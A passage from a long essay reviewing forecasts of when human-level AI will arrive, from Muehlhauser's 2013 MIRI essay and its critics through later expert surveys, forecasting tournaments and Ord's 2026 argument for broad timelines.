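The limits narrowly exclude Hanson's extrapolation and would exclude Aaronson's old guess of thousands of years by a wide margin. But under these assumptions they allow any median from 2031 to 2207. That includes Drum's 2040, if Drum meant it as the middle of a wide range, which would give a 54% chance of AGI by 2043. Yudkowsky's and Shulman's estimates were 45 years apart but both well within the limits, so neither man could have used Muehlhauser's conclusion to show that the other was wrong.

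The constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, and it makes early forecasts look better by spreading them over many decades. Yudkowsky's median would fail if he had been more certain of it. A bell curve centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of ten years would have given AGI a 79% chance of arriving by 2043, and the standard deviation would have needed to be more than about fifteen years to keep that chance under 70%. But Yudkowsky wrote that both he and Shulman had very broad ranges. He also pointed out that someone who says "I don't know" still has to give each decade some probability, and he thought the gap between his "I don't know" and Shulman's was too large to ignore.

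The condition in Muehlhauser's forecast also matters, because it excludes one of the disruptions he discusses. If there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe permanently stops science before anyone builds AGI, the chance of AGI by 2043 falls from 33% to about 30%, and the chance that AGI comes after 2113 or never rises from 26% to about 34%. Both figures remain well under 70%.

If surveys and trends are poor evidence, a forecaster should spread the probability widely, but that doesn't explain why the limits should be thirty and a hundred years rather than, say, twenty and eighty. They are best read as Muehlhauser's judgement of what the evidence could reasonably support. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* later made a similar recommendation for a different reason. It argues that well-informed people disagree so much that the reasonable response is a broad range of dates, and that most people should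 have neither short nor long timelines. This argument relies on expert opinion, since the disagreement counts as evidence only if the people who disagree know something about the subject.

Early and late medians differed partly because people disagreed about how likely the disruptions were. When Shulman said in another discussion that his median was near the end of the century, someone objected that this was much too late. If AGI had still not arrived by 2120, they would conclude that Moore's law had almost stopped within ten or twenty years of 2013, that machine learning had reached a plateau, and that economic growth had slowed. Shulman did not find the claim about Moore's law far-fetched. Transistors were due to shrink to the size of atoms on about that schedule, which seemed to him a reasonable place for the trend to fail. He also noted that AI had already had sixty years of rapidly improving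 hardware, and asked whether it had really come halfway.

### The case for 2025

The engineer's own forecast was for a "hard takeoff" in the 2020s, meaning that AI would go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in a very short time. It was based on the work left to build OpenCog Prime, rather than on surveys or trends. Goertzel and others had published a detailed design for this AGI, most of it still unbuilt. The engineer estimated the remaining work as one would for any software project and got about ten years. A common rule of thumb is to add half again, which gives fifteen, but the engineer went back to ten because AGI research had so little money that a sudden burst of public interest, like the one after Sputnik, could speed it up considerably.

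This model is explicit and its parts can be checked, which is more than most forecasters offered. Its weakness is the assumption that OpenCog Prime would work once built. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, the engineer treated AGI as grind and assumed that the necessary insights already existed. Muehlhauser said that OpenCog looked unpromising to him and that he needed to find a practical way to bet on the apocalypse. He also asked for the one document most likely to change his mind. The engineer named a book of about a thousand pages and admitted it was hard to recommend to anyone still unsure of the project's value.

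The engineer's sharpest criticism was that Muehlhauser was inconsistent, because he had argued that expert forecasts were of little use, yet his own date of 2065 was the midpoint of respectable expert opinion. Muehlhauser did not reply to this point. The charge is not quite accurate, since his date was fifteen to thirty years later than the medians of the surveys from 2009 to 2012. That is roughly where one would end up after correcting them for an excess of optimists, and it is not inconsistent to use weak evidence cautiously. But Muehlhauser did not explain how he arrived at 2065, and he said that no published progress in AI had ever changed his timelines, because the field was advancing about as he expected. It is therefore hard to tell what the date was based on, or what kind of result in AI would have changed it.

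The engineer also asked what MIRI would do differently if it expected AGI around 2025. Muehlhauser answered that, had its staff believed this a year and a half earlier, they would probably have dropped longer-term investments such as the Center for Applied Rationality, a related organisation that teaches reasoning skills, and strategic research like AI forecasting. They would have made the most persuasive case they could that AGI was very near, taken it to every wealthy person they knew, and used the money to hire the best mathematicians willing to work on Friendly AI. They would have done almost nothing apart from that research.

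An early date would thus have changed much of how MIRI spent its money, but MIRI would still have spent it on mathematics. The engineer thought this was the wrong plan for a short timeline. Abstract work on a provably safe design is useless until someone finishes it, and the engineer doubted anyone would in time, so it made more sense to study the AGI designs people were already building and work out safety procedures for those. Muehlhauser replied that the sooner one expected AGI, the more important it was to fund whoever was working on Friendly AI, which for the moment meant MIRI. The engineer, who was deciding whether to donate that summer, named Goertzel's OpenCog Foundation as a clear alternative.

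## What became of its advice and its forecast?

The essay became assigned reading in September 2014, when the online group discussing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached the book's pages on expert opinion. Grace's post for that week, *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, lists four ways Muehlhauser thought forecasters could still do better. They could state their predictions as numbers, aggregate many people's predictions, and split a hard question into parts that are easier to estimate (decomposition). They could also look for signposts, observable events named in advance that would show which future is becoming more likely.

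Grace suggested more projects for people who wanted to help, including a bigger survey of AI scientists with a better response rate and a Delphi study, in which participants answer in several rounds and revise their answers after seeing other people's. Another project was to give policy makers signals they could check, for example by working out what they could infer if some event had not happened by 2030. Forecasters have since tried all four of Muehlhauser's proposals, and their predicted dates for AI still differ by decades.

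### The poll of 2012–13 and the report of 2015

Grace wanted someone to improve on Müller and Bostrom's survey. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a questionnaire to people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the hundred most-cited living authors in AI. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they defined as a machine able to match an ordinary person in most professions. Of 549 people, 170 replied (31%). The median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of existing by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075.

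The 2040 date depends heavily on who replied. People from the AGI conferences supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and their median was 2040. The other three groups had medians between 2048 and 2050. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* also gives 2040 for the most-cited authors, but Müller and Bostrom's own paper gives 2050 for that group and 2040 for all respondents combined.

Müller and Bostrom also asked which research approaches would contribute most to HLMI, and respondents could choose as many as they liked. Cognitive science came first with 48%. Neural networks got 40%, faster hardware 37% and large datasets 36%, although the leading systems of the 2020s came mostly from combining these three. About a third of respondents expected a contribution from methods that were completely unknown at the time. An expert who is wrong about how the field will reach HLMI may still be right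 about the date, but it is harder to see what that date was based on.

Muehlhauser returned to the subject in an October 2015 report for the Open Philanthropy Project, which began with a tighter definition of HLMI. An HLMI would have to do 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics at least as well as the median person paid to do each one. It could have up to six months of training and cost up to 10,000 times as much as the human. Someone worried about losing control of AI might prefer a short list of occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and a higher standard of skill. Hardly any existing forecast used a definition this precise, so Muehlhauser did not know how much he could learn from the surveys about HLMI as he defined it.

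He thought only the poll of the hundred most-cited authors had surveyed a suitable group, chosen by an objective rule. But 71 of the hundred did not reply. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of those 71, chosen at random, to answer, and the two who did gave earlier dates than the average. Two people are too few to show much, but their answers don't support the suspicion that optimists were more willing to reply.

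Muehlhauser still gave hardware trends very little weight. The estimates he quoted for when computers would match the brain at a reasonable price ranged from "already" to 2087. The more popular extrapolations agreed fairly well with expert opinion, but he suspected that many experts had known about these extrapolations for years and based their own dates on them. He also found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in MIRI's collection came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, or the people Kruel had interviewed.

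The essay had named a tipping point in the incentives to develop AI as a possible disruption. Since May 2013, Muehlhauser had come to think that one might be under way. Stuart Russell, an AI scientist at Berkeley, had pointed out that several applications had become good enough to sell. After that, even a small improvement was worth a lot of money, which attracted more investment and led to further improvements. Russell thought industry had probably invested more in five years than governments had in the whole history of the field.

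Muehlhauser wrote that we know "very little" about HLMI timelines. He gave a 70% chance that HLMI was between 10 and 120 years away, but added that if he forgot this answer and someone asked again, he might well say 15 to 90. He was confident only that HLMI would not arrive within ten years. By his definition he was right, since no machine in October 2025 could do the work of an electrician or a nurse at any price.

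### Larger surveys

Muehlhauser wanted someone to repeat the poll of top researchers every three to five years with a larger sample. Grace has come close, leading surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The team wrote to everyone it could reach who had recently published at leading AI venues, rather than recruiting at events about AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports on the 738 people who answered in 2022 and the 2,778 who answered in 2023.

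Only 15% of those invited in 2023 took part, so selection bias could be considerable. In the discussion of *2022 AI expert survey results*, a reader had asked whether MIRI's logo, which appeared on the survey, might have attracted a certain kind of respondent. The reply was that the team had no data on selection bias and no good idea how to measure it. By the next survey they had found some ways. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) explains that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that the team paid people to take part, and that different logos drew similar response rates. The team also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were 84% as likely as the average to respond, and they expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than the rest. Judging by this difference alone, the survey's date would have been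 slightly earlier if everyone had responded. Muehlhauser had worried about the opposite error, that surveys gave dates that were too early. But these checks compare AI researchers only with one another, so they cannot show whether the whole profession is too hopeful.

These surveys define HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a much more demanding definition than Müller and Bostrom's. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. The last shift, of thirteen years, happened in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers may have learned something important about AI in that time, or the publicity may have swayed them, and the survey results don't show which.

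The form of the question mattered even more than the year of the survey. Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the 50% date was 2116, down from 2164 in the 2022 survey. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, since occupations consist of tasks. Part of the gap may arise because only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, and because respondents to the occupation question first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. But nobody knows why the answers are 69 years apart. The form of the question also affected the dates for HLMI. Respondents who had to name a year for each probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who had to name a probability for each year put it 34 years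 away.

One old puzzle has become smaller. Researchers had told Hanson that their fields had covered little of the distance to human ability, and at that pace the rest would take about two centuries. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents in 2023 how far their own areas had come since they started work, the median projection from their answers was 19 years.

Forecasts about AGI can also move in the opposite direction from forecasts about specific tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that included some of the people who had answered in 2016. The year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the 2019 respondents expected AI to write a New York Times bestseller by 2034, while the 2016 respondents had expected it by 2059.

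The closest thing to the Delphi study was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. According to Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) spent four months deliberating, in four stages, on questions about catastrophic risks. Including superforecasters addresses the complaint that AI researchers have no training in forecasting, but someone still has to choose the forecasters. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, notes that his forecasting group, Samotsvety, expected more from AI than the forecasters the institute had picked. He also thinks forecasts are most useful when someone commissions them for a particular decision. MIRI had such a decision to make in 2013, but most people who answer these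 surveys are not advising anyone.

### Predictions that events can test

Someone who forecasts AGI for 2047 gets no feedback for years, so several groups now also ask about the near future. The AI Futures Project, which studies scenarios for advanced AI, collected forecasts for 2025 and scored them afterwards. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median forecast was about right on benchmark scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. The forecasters' median date for HLMI was 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* roughly describes them as junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety, so they were hardly a neutral sample.

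Forecasters with more conservative expectations have often underestimated the speed of AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on three benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems. Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives this last example. It is an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who still decline to name a date for AI smarter than humans.

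The individual tasks that researchers expected to take AI longest were in mathematics. In the preprint on the 2023 survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report that AI researchers expected AI to be able to prove theorems fit for the top journals in 22 years, and to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in 27. The second forecast is odd, because respondents to the same survey expected HLMI, which by definition can do every task, in only 24 years. Each respondent dated only four of the survey's 39 tasks, so most of those who gave a date for HLMI did not also give one for the Millennium Prize problems.

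The Olympiad gold medal would have been a good signpost if people had agreed beforehand what it would mean. In 2022, a forecaster could have said that a gold medal before 2026 would move their date for AGI ten years earlier, or that it would make no difference because competition problems are unusually easy to check. Without such a commitment, forecasters can interpret the medal afterwards to suit the views they already hold. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027. The post gives the company some credit for predicting anything, but asks for a more precise claim and for intermediate predictions that others could check sooner. It also considers the date unlikely.

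### Splitting the question into parts

Forecasts from models that break the question into parts vary more than forecasts based mainly on judgement, although decomposition was supposed to make disagreements easier to find and settle. Grace and colleagues list the median years from several of these models. One that estimates how much computing power AGI needs by comparison with biology gives 2052, and one based on copying a human brain in software gives 2064. Two others give dates after 2100, and a model based on the insights that researchers still need gives a date after 3000. Forecasts based mainly on judgement had medians from 2039 to 2060, apart from the survey question about occupations. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had a median of 2039 in 2023 and 2031 in 2025.

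Models can still help people find which assumption they disagree about. Muehlhauser had tried this in conversation by 2015. He sometimes persuaded people that they were wrong about part of their reasoning, such as how much weight to give past failed predictions, but the date they predicted for AI hardly ever changed. He suspected that these parts of their reasoning had never determined the date, and that the same might be true of his own forecasts.

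### Recent forecasts and the 2043 limit

Muehlhauser advised against being confident that AGI would arrive within thirty years, or by 2043. The most recent large panel is still far from confident that it will. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts from April and May of that year. The forecasts were about a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, while superforecasters said 2047.

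Individual forecasters mostly give earlier dates. The philosopher Toby Ord collects several of these forecasts in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, has a median of 2030. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, gave 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a human. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI co-founder whom Ord uses as an example of long timelines, gave 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than they did in 2023, because Kokotajlo's dates have moved later and Erdil's earlier.

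The table compares four forecasts, including Ord's own, with the 2043 limit. The panel's last figure is based on the assumption that the probability rises evenly between 2039 and 2050. Kokotajlo's last figure is the probability his forecast already assigns to the years before 2037.

| Forecaster | Event | Median year | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | AGI, by the panel's own agreement | 2050, if it comes before 2100 | About 27% |
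| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | Under 50% |
| Ord | AI that could take over the world if it had bad goals, and that doubles the speed of science | 2038 | Over 50% |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | At least 76% |

If being confident means being at least 70% sure, Kokotajlo is confident that AGI will arrive by 2043, but the expert panel, at 27%, is not. The panel's figure is slightly lower than the 33% implied by Muehlhauser's 2013 median of 2065, though the panel defines AGI more strictly than some do.

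The panel may have been too cautious about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measuring length by the time a human expert needs. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, shortly before the survey closed, METR, the organisation that runs this test, added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose result was 3.1 hours. AI had covered most of the predicted gain with more than seven months to go. This favours the earlier dates, but how strongly is less clear, because the test covers only software and the panel's definition of AGI covers nearly every office profession.

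### Planning without a date

Ord thinks all this evidence still calls for wide uncertainty. He gives an 80% chance that transformative AI is between 3 and 100 years away, and points out that people known for short timelines are also quite uncertain. Kokotajlo's 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Quoting only a median of 2030 hides this uncertainty, and if that year passes without transformative AI, the public may decide that the forecaster was wrong.

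Ord gives more specific advice than Muehlhauser did about how to act under so much uncertainty. He argues that governments should prepare for an early arrival, because they would be least ready for it. But he thinks people who already specialise in AI risk may be neglecting work that takes five years or more to pay off, such as founding a research field or writing a book. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a five-year project keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A project that was several times better than the alternatives before this discount is often still the best choice after it.

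The first commenter on Forethought's essay at the Effective Altruism Forum accepts that the range of dates should be wide but argues that most people should still plan for short timelines. The commenter gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. At those odds, the book would keep only half its value if it could no longer help once that happened. The commenter's other reasons depend less on the odds. The commenter argues that an early arrival would be more dangerous, and that it is easier to plan for because less will have changed by then. The commenter also expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AGI comes late, whereas work aimed at long timelines tends to be less useful if AGI comes early.

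This is a good argument for giving early dates more weight than their probability alone justifies, and Ord agrees with it up to a point. They disagree about whether people in the field already do this enough, and neither of them measured it. The argument is weaker for work that takes a long time. If a new research field takes ten years to build, people have to start now for it to exist in 2036, even if they think the field will probably come too late.
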